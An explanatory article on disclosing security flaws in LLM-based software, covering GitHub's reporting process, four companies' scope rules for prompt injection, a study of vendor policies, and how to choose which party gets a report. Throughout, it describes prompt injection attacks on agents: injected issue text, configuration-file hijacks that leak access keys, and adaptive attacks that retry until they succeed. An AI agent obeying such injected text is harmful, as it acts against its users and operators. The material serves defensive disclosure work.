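# Reporting, fixing and publishing security flaws in software that embeds language models

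## How flaws in software built on language models are reported and fixed

Vulnerability disclosure means telling the people who look after a piece of software about a security flaw in it, and then telling the public. A vulnerability, in the ordinary sense, is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's owners meant to prevent, such as reading a private file or running a command on their machine. The reporter is the person who finds the flaw and passes it on. In open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and copy, reports go to the maintainers, who have the authority to accept changes and release new versions. Many maintainers are unpaid.

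Much software now builds a prompt, sends it to a large language model (LLM), which is a program that predicts how a text continues, and uses the output, often to run tools. Such software is called an LLM pipeline, and the prompt is the text the model receives. An agent is a language model set up to act through such tools, for instance a shell, a browser or an email account. This software has the same coding errors as any other, plus a weakness of its own called prompt injection, in which text from a stranger steers the model. People mostly report both through channels that developers built for coding errors.

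### A bot that labels issues

A hypothetical small project keeps its code on GitHub, a platform that hosts repositories (a project's files and the history of every change to them). Users report problems to the maintainers by opening issues, which are public posts with a title and a body. The maintainers are tired of sorting these by hand, so they set up a bot that labels each new issue, for example as "bug" or "documentation".

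When someone opens an issue, GitHub starts the bot. A software library combines the maintainers' instructions with the issue's title and body into a single prompt and sends it to a model provider, the company that runs the model. The model returns a few lines of text, which a connector turns into an action on GitHub, in this case attaching a label. The connector can also post comments, close issues and change files, because the maintainers gave it a general access key. Five parties are involved in the bot: the outside developers who wrote the library, those who wrote the connector, the model provider, the project that deployed the bot, and GitHub as the hosting platform.

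Anyone with an account can open an issue, but only the maintainers should be able to close other people's issues or change the code. This separation is a trust boundary, which data or commands from a less trusted party should not cross unchecked. The bot is on both sides of the boundary because it reads what strangers write and has the maintainers' permissions.

Suppose the bot keeps a log by pasting each issue's title into a shell command. A title with the right punctuation will end that command and start another, which the machine then runs. This is an ordinary coding flaw that doesn't involve the model, and it would remain if the maintainers replaced the model with a list of keywords. The well-known fix is to pass the title to the logging program as a separate piece of data that the shell never interprets, so that no title can start a command.

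Suppose the maintainers have made this repair. A stranger then opens an issue that describes a crash and ends with an instruction for the model to close every open issue. The library puts the instruction into the prompt with everything else, the model outputs requests to close the issues, and the connector carries them out. The instruction is a prompt injection, meaning text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. A prompt injection is indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads, such as a web page or, here, an issue. Developers and researchers disagree about when such a weakness counts as a vulnerability.

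A jailbreak is a user's own attempt to make a model produce content it is meant to refuse. For example, one of the maintainers might type a forbidden request directly into the bot, framed as a scene from a novel, until the model complies. No outside text has crossed the project's trust boundary, and the rule that failed is the provider's. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, distinguishes it from jailbreaking by how the application builds its prompt. If the application does not join trusted text to untrusted text, there is no prompt injection, even if a user can get the model to produce forbidden content.

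### Instructions and data in one stream

Confusing data with commands is an old problem. Telephone networks once carried their control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling into the phone. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) traces the fix to Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard that moved the commands to a separate channel. Databases have a similar flaw called SQL injection, in which a visitor types part of a database command into a web form and the site runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text apart from the command so that the database engine never interprets the text as an instruction.

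No one has found an equivalent of parameterised queries for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that a model does not handle instructions and data separately. It receives one run of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts the next one, so the maintainers' request and the stranger's sentence reach it in the same form. Developers can make attacks harder by putting tags around the stranger's text or training a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, but these measures do not create a boundary between instructions and data. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

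His alternative is to treat the model as a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges can trick into using them, and to assume that the trick will sometimes work. The safeguard then has to be in ordinary code outside the model. For the bot, the maintainers could restrict the connector to attaching one label from a fixed list. An injected sentence could still get an issue mislabelled, but it could not close anything. David C also passes on a stricter rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Taken literally, this rule would stop the bot from labelling strangers' issues, since strangers cannot normally label issues on GitHub. To keep using the bot on those issues, the maintainers would have to decide that a wrong label does little enough harm to accept.

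Real flaws often mix the two kinds. If the bot pastes the model's chosen label into a shell command, an injected sentence can make the model return a "label" that contains a command, and the attack needs both weaknesses. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 public security notices from GitHub, dated January 2025 to January 2026, that mentioned LLM-related components. They found no new class of coding weakness. The most common was code injection, with 24 occurrences, and one form of command injection had 22. When they labelled 100 of the notices by hand against a standard list of LLM risks, prompt injection accounted for 18%, and 37% of the notices combined several risks. The sample includes only flaws that somebody had accepted and published, so it leaves out prompt injections that maintainers rejected.

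### Private first, public later

In coordinated disclosure, the reporter tells the maintainers privately and publishes the details after a fix or an agreed date. In full disclosure, the reporter publishes them without waiting for a fix. An embargo is the period in which everyone who knows of the flaw agrees to keep it secret. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) draws on his time leading the Go programming language's security team to describe the bargain behind the embargo: reporters offer insight and confidentiality, and in return maintainers owe them prompt answers and credit. He also argues that AI has weakened the case for secrecy.

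The coordinated approach became the norm partly through a change of name. Microsoft used to advocate "responsible disclosure", which meant keeping a researcher's report private until the vendor had a fix or a workaround, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Revises Policy on Reporting Security Flaws* (2010). Supporters of full disclosure objected. Microsoft cited the "endless debate" between the camps when it replaced "responsible" with "coordinated" in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010). Many people avoid the older word because it implies that anyone who publishes on other terms is irresponsible. In Computerworld's *Drop responsible from bug disclosures Microsoft urges*, the researcher Dino Dai Zovi called it "a loaded term", but he judged the new policy "more evolutionary than revolutionary" and asked for a 60-day limit like the one Google had proposed.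 Microsoft accepted earlier publication where attacks were already under way, as eWeek's *Microsoft Talks Security Vulnerability Disclosure* reported. GitHub's current advice, in *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities*, concedes more to the critics. It says reporters should go to the maintainers first, but may publish after a time if nobody answers or if the maintainers ask them to wait too long.

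### The route on GitHub

A reporter who has found the shell-command flaw in the bot should start with the project's security policy, its published rules on what to report and how. GitHub's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) for open source projects* (2022) directs reporters to a file named SECURITY.md, in the repository's top folder or in one named "docs" or ".github". If the project has no policy, GitHub recommends opening an issue that asks for a security contact. The issue is public immediately, so it should contain nothing about the flaw.

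Many projects also accept private vulnerability reports through a form on the repository's pages. GitHub launched this channel in November 2022 (*Privately report vulnerabilities to repository maintainers*, 2022), and maintainers have to switch it on. Before that, reporters often had to resort to email, which can look like phishing or go unnoticed, as the researcher Marco Squarcina observed in GitHub's *Private vulnerability reporting now generally available* (2023). By default the form asks for a summary, details, a statement of impact and a proof of concept, a demonstration that someone can exploit the flaw. Reporters can use an optional box to declare that AI helped to find or write up the flaw. When they submit the form, GitHub adds them as collaborators, with a credit pending.

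At the end of November, Evans (2026) reported in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that researchers were using private reporting "at record scale". GitHub had begun to limit daily submissions in October because bulk and automated reports were burying the ones that mattered, as Vaughan-Nichols (2026) explained in *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports*. Under the current limits, listed in GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability*, one person may file up to 25 reports in 24 hours, with at most five to any one repository, and each repository accepts ten in total by default. Maintainers can change their repository's total and exempt reporters they trust. A newcomer with a genuine finding can still be blocked if the repository has already reached its limit that day.

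The report goes to whoever administers the repository, which in most projects is one person, according to *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation security initiative. GitHub notifies that person only if their settings allow it. The report starts with the status "Triage", and the maintainer can ask questions, close it or accept it. Closing is common. Maintainers of Lodash, a widely used JavaScript library, close about 95% of the reports they receive, including many whose proof of concept runs. An accepted report becomes a draft advisory, the unpublished version of a public notice that names the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. Maintainers can discuss the draft with the reporter in ordinary comments, or among themselves in confidential ones, according to GitHub's *Managing privately reported security vulnerabilities*. Since November 2026, organisations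 on some paid plans can also give chosen people access to advisories without making them administrators, according to GitHub's *Security advisory permissions are now generally available* (2026).

The maintainer or the reporter can open a temporary private fork, a hidden copy of the repository. Someone writes the fix there and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers review and may merge. To avoid leaks, GitHub blocks outside integrations from accessing the fork, including the automated tests that many projects run on every change, so the bot's maintainers would have to run their tests by hand. GitHub also does not enforce the project's usual protection rules when the fix is merged, according to its *Collaborating in a temporary private fork to resolve a repository security vulnerability*.

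An administrator then merges all the fork's pull requests at once. Anyone can now read the fix in the public code, although the advisory explaining it is still a draft. Alpha-Omega points out that each merged change is titled "Merge commit from fork", which an attentive outsider could well recognise. The maintainers therefore have reason to release a new version and publish the advisory quickly. Before publishing, they should enter the number of the fixed version in the advisory. GitHub's *Publishing a repository security advisory* warns that otherwise Dependabot, GitHub's alert service for projects that depend on vulnerable packages, will notify users of the flaw without offering them a safe version. Publishing also deletes the private fork and its review comments.

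An administrator can use the same form to request a CVE identifier, the number by which a publicly known vulnerability is catalogued, while the advisory is still a draft. GitHub can assign these numbers unless another body already covers the project. It usually reviews the request within 72 hours, reserves a number if the flaw qualifies, and publishes the record once the advisory is public. According to GitHub's *Repository security advisories*, GitHub may then take up to another 72 hours after publication to review the advisory and add it to the central database it uses to send the alerts.

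Who can see what, at each stage:

| Stage | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Security policy | Anyone |
| Private report | The reporter, and the repository's owners, administrators and security managers |
| Draft advisory | The same people, and any collaborators they add |
| Confidential comments on it | Maintainers with write access to the repository; a reporter without that access sees nothing |
| Temporary private fork | Administrators and collaborators on the advisory |
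| Merged fix and new release | Anyone, as code |
| Published advisory | Anyone, for the current text and accepted credits; only collaborators, for the conversation behind it |
| CVE record | Anyone, once the advisory is public |

The route is meant to end in a repaired version. That is realistic for the shell-command flaw, but against the sentence that tells the model to close every issue, a new version may only make the attack harder or limit the damage. When no fix is planned, GitHub advises maintainers to say so plainly in the advisory and give users steps that reduce the risk. Anyone else running the bot could start by replacing its general access key with one that cannot change files.

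## When a prompt injection counts as a security vulnerability

Before the maintainers of the issue bot choose a remedy, they have to decide whether the stranger's sentence has exposed a vulnerability. The answer depends on the organisation, because each one sets its own scope (the kinds of flaw it accepts) in its security policy or in the terms of its bug bounty, a programme that pays for accepted reports.

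Microsoft grades a prompt injection by the harm it does. The maintainers of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, accept one only if it gets past a protection in the software. OpenAI pays for attacks that work at least half the time, and Google lists the attacks that qualify. These rules overlap, since OpenAI also requires harm and most entries on Google's list are harms, but they lead to different decisions on the same attack often enough to matter to the person reporting it.

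### Microsoft: how much harm

Microsoft's severity table for AI systems defines prompt injection as the ability to insert instructions that make a model generate unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". The flaw is Critical if an attacker can steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything (a zero-click attack). If the victim has to click on something, it is Important. The table also lists a milder impact, influence over what the model writes. Microsoft assesses content problems separately and decides only whether they are in scope, without grading their severity, considering how detailed the model's answer was and whether the same information was available elsewhere.

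The words "another user" exclude most jailbreaks, because a person who manipulates a model in their own session has not touched anyone else's data. The same distinction accounts for how Microsoft treats text that a model reveals. Microsoft says that extracting a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's text, "is not considered to be a vulnerability". Extracting what another user typed is a vulnerability, even though an attacker might use the same trick, and Microsoft grades it Important if the material is confidential and Low if it is general or public.

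If Microsoft ran the issue bot, an injected sentence that closed every issue would fit the wording for Critical, because the bot acts with the maintainers' authority and nobody has to click anything. If the maintainers restricted the connector to attaching labels, the same sentence would only produce a wrong label, and the severity rating would drop sharply. To place the flaw in Microsoft's severity table, a reporter therefore has to find out what the model can reach, because a screenshot of it following a stranger's instruction is not enough.

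### OpenClaw: whether a protection failed

OpenClaw can run shell commands on its host computer, read and write files, and send messages through WhatsApp, Slack and other services. Its *Security trust model* lists common findings that the maintainers close without action, including "Prompt-injection-only chains without a policy, auth, or sandbox bypass." Here "auth" is the login check, and a sandbox is an environment that restricts what a program can access. If OpenClaw reads a malicious web page and then does something its settings already allowed, the attack has bypassed none of these protections, so the maintainers close the report.

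The maintainers assume that anyone who can get text to the model may be able to manipulate it. They tell operators, the people who install and configure the agent, to decide first who may talk to it, then where it may act, and to rely on the model's judgement last. They say most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". The maintainers are responsible for whether the limits that operators set are enforced.

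Counting a prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it bypasses a protection gives maintainers something definite to repair, but it also means that a product with fewer protections has fewer that can be bypassed. By default, OpenClaw lets the agent run commands on its host without asking for approval, which the maintainers describe as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". On a default installation, a web page that gets the agent to run a destructive command has therefore crossed no boundary, because the project put none between the model and the shell. An operator who had switched approvals on and found an injection that skipped them would have a better case for reporting a vulnerability. Even then, the maintainers call approvals guardrails and recommend a sandbox to anyone who needs strong separation.

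OpenClaw's pages are not entirely consistent. Its security programme page includes the sentence "Nothing is out of scope" and lists indirect injection among the risks. This is compatible with the list of closed findings, since in context the sentence refers to products. But the same page describes commands as denied by default unless they are on an approved list, while the trust model describes the opposite default. Anyone reporting an injected command to OpenClaw should check which setting applied in the version they tested, because the verdict may depend on it.

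### OpenAI: how often the attack works

OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty on March 25 for problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". The company can therefore pay for a report of a prompt injection without deciding whether it is a security vulnerability. An injection by a third party qualifies when the attacker's text can reliably hijack a victim's agent, such as a browser agent, and make it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. The reporter must be able to reproduce the behaviour at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although the company periodically runs private programmes for particular kinds, such as those that produce dangerous biological information. Staff can move reports between this programme and OpenAI's older one for security flaws.

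A threshold of this kind makes reports easier to check, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Brown and Jaycox (2024) wrote in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that when Google's staff failed to reproduce a report, they couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake, the reporter had, or the behaviour simply occurs "about once every hundred times". A tester needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-hundred event at least once, but five attempts give a 97% chance if the attack works half the time.

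Attackers can usually repeat an attack with little effort. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works 5% of the time is far below OpenAI's threshold, but it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Someone who emailed it to 1,000 people whose assistants read their mail could expect about 50 successes. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide which reports to pay for, given how long they take to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. A project that used it to define a vulnerability would reject reports of attacks worth fixing. The percentage also depends on what the reporter counts as one attempt.

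### Google: which kind of attack

In October 2025 Google started a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program for flaws in which interaction with a language model or another generative system is integral, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend) were out of scope. The same article lists attacks that qualify, including those that modify a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, or persistently manipulate the victim's AI environment. Prompt injection is an obvious way to do any of these, so the exclusion probably does not rule out every attack that uses it.

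*Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a 2026 poster by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo for the DEF CON 34 hacker conference, stated that the programme includes data theft and "rogue actions" caused by indirect prompt injection. heise's *Google*, a German news report from the programme's launch, had already mentioned injections that the victim cannot see and that change the state of the victim's account. Google excludes injections that affect only content and asks users to report them through each product's feedback functions, because it does not consider a reward programme the right format.

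Google's rewards depend on the type of harm and the product affected. SecurityWeek reported that Google pays up to $20,000 for a report of an attack that modifies a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gmail, and up to $15,000 for one in a standard product. Reports of data theft earn up to $15,000 in flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 in Google's other AI products. Bonuses can raise the highest award to $30,000.

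A list like Google's lets reporters judge whether a finding is likely to be accepted before they spend a week on it. Such a list works badly when it names a technique, because "prompt injection" covers both a chatbot made to talk like a pirate and an assistant made to forward someone's mail. Reporters to Google do better when they name the effect of the attack.

### The argument that prompt injection is not a bug

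Behind many refusals is an argument about language models in general. On this view prompt injection is a property of models, much as being open to persuasion is a property of people, and a report of it does not identify a defect. The steps are:

1. An attacker can phrase an injection in an unlimited number of ways.
2. No patch stops all of them.
3. A report demonstrates one phrasing, or a few.
4. A vulnerability is a specific defect that a developer can repair.
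5. So no single report of prompt injection identifies a vulnerability.

Brown and Jaycox wrote that any particular model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, and that fully mitigating them may be infeasible. They were explaining why Google excluded jailbreaks, whereas the version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* in force before October 2025 accepted some prompt injections. But the same reasoning applies to prompt injections, because both kinds of attack use ordinary language, which can be paraphrased endlessly.

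The second step rests on David C's point that a model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens, and the measurements are consistent with this. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks on agents in 41 scenarios. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The page also cites success rates above 80% against leading defences once human attackers adapt to them. Newer models have replaced those in the contest and may resist better, but the second step fails only if the success rate reaches zero and stays there against persistent attackers.

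Step 3 creates a difficulty for anyone who pays for reports. Google rewards the first person to report a bug, and Brown and Jaycox explained that its staff found it hard to tell when two jailbreaks were duplicates. A company that paid for a report of one phrasing and blocked it could then owe money for the next phrasing, and so on indefinitely. OpenAI took the same position in an earlier policy, which described model security issues as "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

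The first problem is step 4. Developers do recognise vulnerabilities that they cannot repair, which is why GitHub gives advice on what to write in an advisory when no fix is coming. Step 3 also leaves out what a good report contains. SQL injection has an unlimited number of attack strings too, but the flaw is the place in the site's code where a visitor's text becomes part of a command. A report on an LLM pipeline can likewise identify the path from text that a stranger can write, through the model that reads it, to what the model can do with a particular access key. Every phrasing of the attack has to take that path, so closing it stops them all.

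### What the surrounding software can fix

According to this reply, the defect lies in developers' choices about what the model may read and do. For example, OpenClaw's agent could change some of its saved settings, and the software guarded the sensitive ones with a denylist, which blocks the changes it lists and lets all others through. The maintainers could fix this without making the model harder to trick. According to a record in OSV (2026), a database of flaws in open-source packages, version 2026.4.23 replaced the denylist with an allowlist, which permits changes to a few named settings and rejects all others.

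OpenClaw's maintainers rated a flaw in the guard on saved settings as high severity, even though only the owner of an installation can reach the vulnerable function. They did so because OpenClaw's security design treats the language model as untrusted, and the guard was an explicit boundary between model and operator. So although the project closes "prompt-injection-only" reports, it still treats a manipulated model as an attacker wherever it has built a control to restrict the model. Another OpenClaw advisory, in GitLab's advisory database, lists the impact as prompt injection that may alter the agent's behaviour and lead to unintended tool use or disclosure.

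Google has also made changes in response to reports about its AI products. In the first year that it offered rewards for reports about generative AI, it received over 140, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. Brown and Jaycox noted that this was similar to the rate across Google's whole reward programme. The comparison is rough, because the 140 included flaws other than prompt injection and jailbreaks were out of scope.

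Developers can stop a prompt injection from triggering actions or leaking data by withdrawing a permission, but this does much less against a distorted summary. A tool that summarises web pages has to read the page and write text, and an attacker needs only those two abilities to distort the summary. Developers can't remove either ability without breaking the tool, though they can show the source next to the summary, which helps a careful reader.

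Some products also need the dangerous combination to work. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages and sends replies can leak mail, and removing its ability to send would stop the leak but also stop it from replying. Google's earlier rules described abuse risks in general as "often inherent to product features" and said they call for protections more often than for switching a feature off. Developers can usually make leaks harder, for instance by asking the user to confirm any recipient the assistant has not written to before. Reasonable maintainers will disagree about how much restriction to require, because the decision involves usefulness as well as security.

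It also matters who made the choice. The issue bot's maintainers, not the outside developers who wrote the library, gave the connector a general access key. OpenClaw's maintainers attribute most such choices to the operator. That seems fair for a setting the operator changed. It is less convincing for a default, because an operator who leaves a default alone has not chosen it, and the project could change it in its next release. A reporter who wants OpenClaw to reconsider injected commands would do better to argue against the default than to send another injection that works.

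### Five cases under the four rules

Each company's programme covers only its own products, so the table applies each rule as if the company that wrote it had also made the software. Where the rules do not mention a case, the entry is an inference from their wording. In the first case, a user gets an assistant to print its system prompt. In the second, hidden text on a web page makes an assistant give a false summary of the page. In the third, an incoming message makes an assistant forward the user's mail to an attacker without a click from the user. In the fourth, a coding agent runs a harmful command given in the title of an issue. In the fifth, injected text leads an agent to propose a harmful action, and the user approves it.

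| Case | Microsoft (harm) | OpenClaw (boundary) | OpenAI (reliability) | Google (category) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed system prompt | No, by an express rule | No, unless it got past a protection | Not named; might count as proprietary information | Under the rules before October 2025, only if the prompt held sensitive information |
| Distorted summary | Neither Critical nor Important; a matter of content | No | Normally no, without a harmful action or a leak | No, unless the manipulation persists |
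| Leaked email | Critical | No, if the settings let the agent read and send mail | Yes, if it works at least half the time | Yes |
| Command run from an issue title | Critical, if it uses another person's privileges and needs no click | No, if the settings allowed the command; yes, if it escaped a sandbox or broke a policy | Yes, if it works at least half the time | Yes, if it changes the victim's account or data |
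| Harmful action the user approved | Important, if approval counts as a click | No, unless the software ran something other than what it showed | Unclear; the rule makes no exception for approval | Doubtful, since the victim saw the request |

OpenClaw and the three companies treat the leaked email differently, and much of the difference comes from who runs the software. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google operate services for large numbers of customers and decide what their assistants can do. OpenClaw's maintainers distribute a program that others configure. A small project that ships a bot with fixed permissions may otherwise resemble OpenClaw, but like the companies, it decides what its bot can do, so it would have little justification for copying OpenClaw's rule.

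In the issue title case, the reporter should first establish whether the model played any part. The verdicts in the table apply only if the title led the model to run the command, not if the command ran because of a coding error like the one in the issue bot's log.

The approved action is the hardest of the five. If the request on the screen misdescribes what the agent is about to do, the user has approved something else, and the developers can fix how the software displays requests. If the description was accurate and the user clicked anyway, OpenClaw's rule implies that the safeguard worked and the user made a bad decision. Microsoft's wording suggests otherwise, since it still rates an attack that needs a click as Important. Microsoft's approach seems better for agents that ask for approval many times a day, because people who see a stream of harmless requests tend to stop reading them.

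### What the policies of 264 vendors cover

Four sets of rules are too few to show what is normal. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examines the published policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. Piao, Li and Woods drew the companies from the market research firm Gartner's lists for nine AI-related product categories. They looked for each company's way to report flaws in standard contact files on company websites, on the main bug bounty platforms, through web searches and on the company's own site. They collected 168 policy documents and found that 48 companies mentioned AI-related flaws. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages from those 48 companies and agreed closely. The team also used archived copies to track changes to the policies up to August 2025.

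Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a flaw. Only 18% mentioned AI risks. Companies that provide models did best; 8% had no channel and 48% mentioned AI. Among vendors of data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

Piao and colleagues then counted how often the policies placed each type of flaw in or out of scope:

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope | Share in scope |
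|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Bypassed permissions | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (a confident false statement) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

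The shares are calculated from the counts; the paper also gives slightly different figures for harmful output (42%) and hallucination (17%). Vendors accept a flaw most readily when the policy defines it by the security rule it breaks, and 91% of flaws defined this way were in scope. Prompt injection is in the middle of the table, as one would expect of a term that covers both stolen data and silly answers. The numbers are small, however. If three of the ten policies that included prompt injection had excluded it, its share would have been 50%.

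Eight vendors justified exclusions by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said the behaviour was expected. Five cited poor reproducibility and four cited low risk. Only two said that they could not patch the problem. In their written policies, vendors therefore rarely argue on philosophical grounds that prompt injection is not a bug. A reporter who can show real harm has answered their most common objection.

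Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. The 46 proactive vendors clarify which AI reports they want or at least offer a separate address for them. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports. Another 115 vendors are silent, meaning they have a way to receive reports but have not updated their policies for AI. The remaining 103 are labelled restrictive, which is harsh for the 96 that simply have no reporting channel. The other seven explicitly refuse AI reports, though one of them, the bank Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary.

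A vendor may fix AI flaws even if its policy does not mention them. The policy of Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, did not mention AI flaws, yet Cursor had patched one in which prompt injection led its agent to run arbitrary code. Vendors generally do not pay less for AI flaws than for other flaws. Of 33 bounty programs with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws and four paid less.

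The study describes what companies wrote, which can differ greatly from what they do, as Cursor shows. The researchers could not see private bounty programmes or internal testing. Because Gartner's lists favour established commercial products, the results may not hold for small vendors that build on someone else's model, and are even less likely to hold for volunteer projects like the one with the issue bot.

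### What has changed since August 2025

The two largest changes both concern agents that act for a user. Google's separate programme came two months after the study's data ended. Google's earlier rules already accepted injections that were invisible to victims and changed their accounts, so the scope changed less than the headlines suggested. However, the top reward for such a flaw rose from $13,337 to $20,000 before bonuses. The reward programme for Google's Chrome browser also now has categories for flaws in AI features (*VRP 2025 Year in Review*). By April 2026, Google's threat researchers were calling indirect prompt injection a top priority for the security community (*AI threats in the wild*, 2026).

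OpenAI's policy changed more. Piao and colleagues had listed OpenAI among the vendors that send AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel, but since March 2026 it has paid for injections that reliably make an agent act against its user. The new terms still reflect part of the old argument. For harms outside its listed categories, OpenAI will consider a reward if the report points to "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A report that traces a path through the software can meet this condition, but one about a cleverly worded prompt usually cannot.

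Both public programmes still exclude jailbreaks and plain content problems. Neither change helps a reporter who finds a problem in a product from one of the 96 vendors that had no reporting channel, or from a company that builds on OpenAI's or Google's models but has never published a policy.

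## Who should receive the report

A report can describe a serious flaw that is clearly within a company's scope and still go to someone who can't fix it. For example, if a sentence written by a stranger makes an issue bot close every issue, that sentence has passed through software from several parties. The reporter has to work out which of them can stop it from happening again.

### Why one flaw has several owners

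GitHub Actions is a service that runs automated jobs when something happens in a repository. A project describes each job in a workflow, a file that lists what to run and when. The workflow usually calls an action, a ready-made component that other developers maintain. In an LLM pipeline, the action may start an agent that uses a provider's model.

*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu et al., 2026) calls such a workflow hijackable when an attacker's text gets into the prompt, the agent can reach secrets such as access keys, and it has tools that can read and disclose them. The attack needs all three conditions, and different people often control them, so the project, the action's maintainers and the model provider can each correctly say that someone else could have prevented the theft. The project chooses which events start the workflow and which keys to give it. The action's maintainers choose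 the agent's default tools and may restrict who can start it. The model provider influences how readily the model follows a stranger's instructions.

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that three parties could have stopped. Coding agents look in a repository for a configuration file and treat its contents as instructions from the project. If an outsider proposes a change that includes such a file, the workflow downloads the proposed version, and the agent reviewing the change follows the outsider's instructions. The agent could then find an access key that GitHub's download component had stored alongside the code. The agent's developers could stop loading configuration from unapproved changes, GitHub could store the key elsewhere, and the project could require a maintainer's approval before the agent starts. Two of the configuration-file attacks also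 worked on GitLab and Hugging Face, so a fix by GitHub alone would not have been enough.

### Finding the party that can remove the harm

The right recipient is usually the party that could remove the harm by changing its own code, defaults or settings. If several parties could, the reporter should send the main report to the one whose change would protect the most people, and tell the others if they can do something useful in the meantime. This rule depends on who can act, which is often easier to establish than who is to blame.

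An unsafe default in a shared component can be reported to the component's supplier. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,392 workflows that use AI components and confirmed 496 exploitable flaws. One was in an official example that Google supplied with its action for running Gemini. In the example, the model chose labels for a batch of issues and a script applied them. The script checked the labels but not the issue numbers, so a stranger's issue could get the model to relabel somebody else's. More than 100 workflows had adopted the example or a close variant. After Wang and colleagues reported the flaw, Google corrected the example and added advice to its security guidelines about restricting who can start the agent.

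Google was the right recipient because most projects do not add protections of their own. In 881 workflows where a stranger's text could reach a model or a script that used the model's answer, the action's built-in restrictions protected 38%, while restrictions written into the workflow protected 6.4%. Yet only 21 of the 1,033 actions that Wang and colleagues examined offered any control over who could start them.

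A repair to a shared component may not reach everyone who copied it. GitHub's official template for summarising new issues pasted the model's answer into a shell command, the same combination of prompt injection and coding error as in the issue bot described earlier. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but Wang and colleagues found 93 workflows that still contained the old version. GitHub could not update these copies because they belonged to the projects that had made them. The researchers reported the flaw to those projects and recommended the corrected template.

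A report about a careless setting in one project should go to that project. OpenAI's action for running its Codex agent lets a project list the GitHub users who may start it. The workflow that labelled issues in OpenAI's own Codex repository allowed everyone. The action's control worked as designed, so a report to its maintainers would have achieved little, and the right recipient was the team that maintained the workflow. OpenAI acknowledged the report. As with the issue bot, the team could not simply shut strangers out, but it could restrict what the agent could do. The issue bot's general access key is the same sort of problem, so the report about it should go to the project that supplied the key.

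When many projects make the same mistake with a shared component, it is worth telling the component's maintainers too. Of the 496 confirmed flaws, 393 involved one GitHub action that sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer. The unsafe scripts that used the answer belonged to the projects, but GitHub might prevent some of these mistakes by making the action return answers in a restricted format, as Wang and colleagues recommend for actions in general.

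To check whether the weakness is in the model, a reporter can try the same attack with a different one, if the software allows it. Fendley and colleagues tested three actions with three models each, using a program that rewrote its attack after every failure, up to ten times. It eventually succeeded with all nine combinations. In Google's action, it needed an average of 2.3 rounds against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and six against the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. The better model delayed the attack but didn't prevent it, which suggests that the tools and keys are what need fixing. Newer models have since replaced these, and Isbarov and colleagues say that leading models increasingly resist instructions in issue text. They still found at least one serious attack that worked against each of the four providers' agents they tested.

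The model provider should get the main report when only the provider can remove the harm, for example when one model obeys a form of hidden text that others ignore. Even then, the project running the agent may be able to reduce the agent's permissions long before a new model is ready. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each make both models and actions, so a report to any of them should name the component at fault. Otherwise a report about an action's default tools may go to a model behaviour team whose rules exclude such reports.

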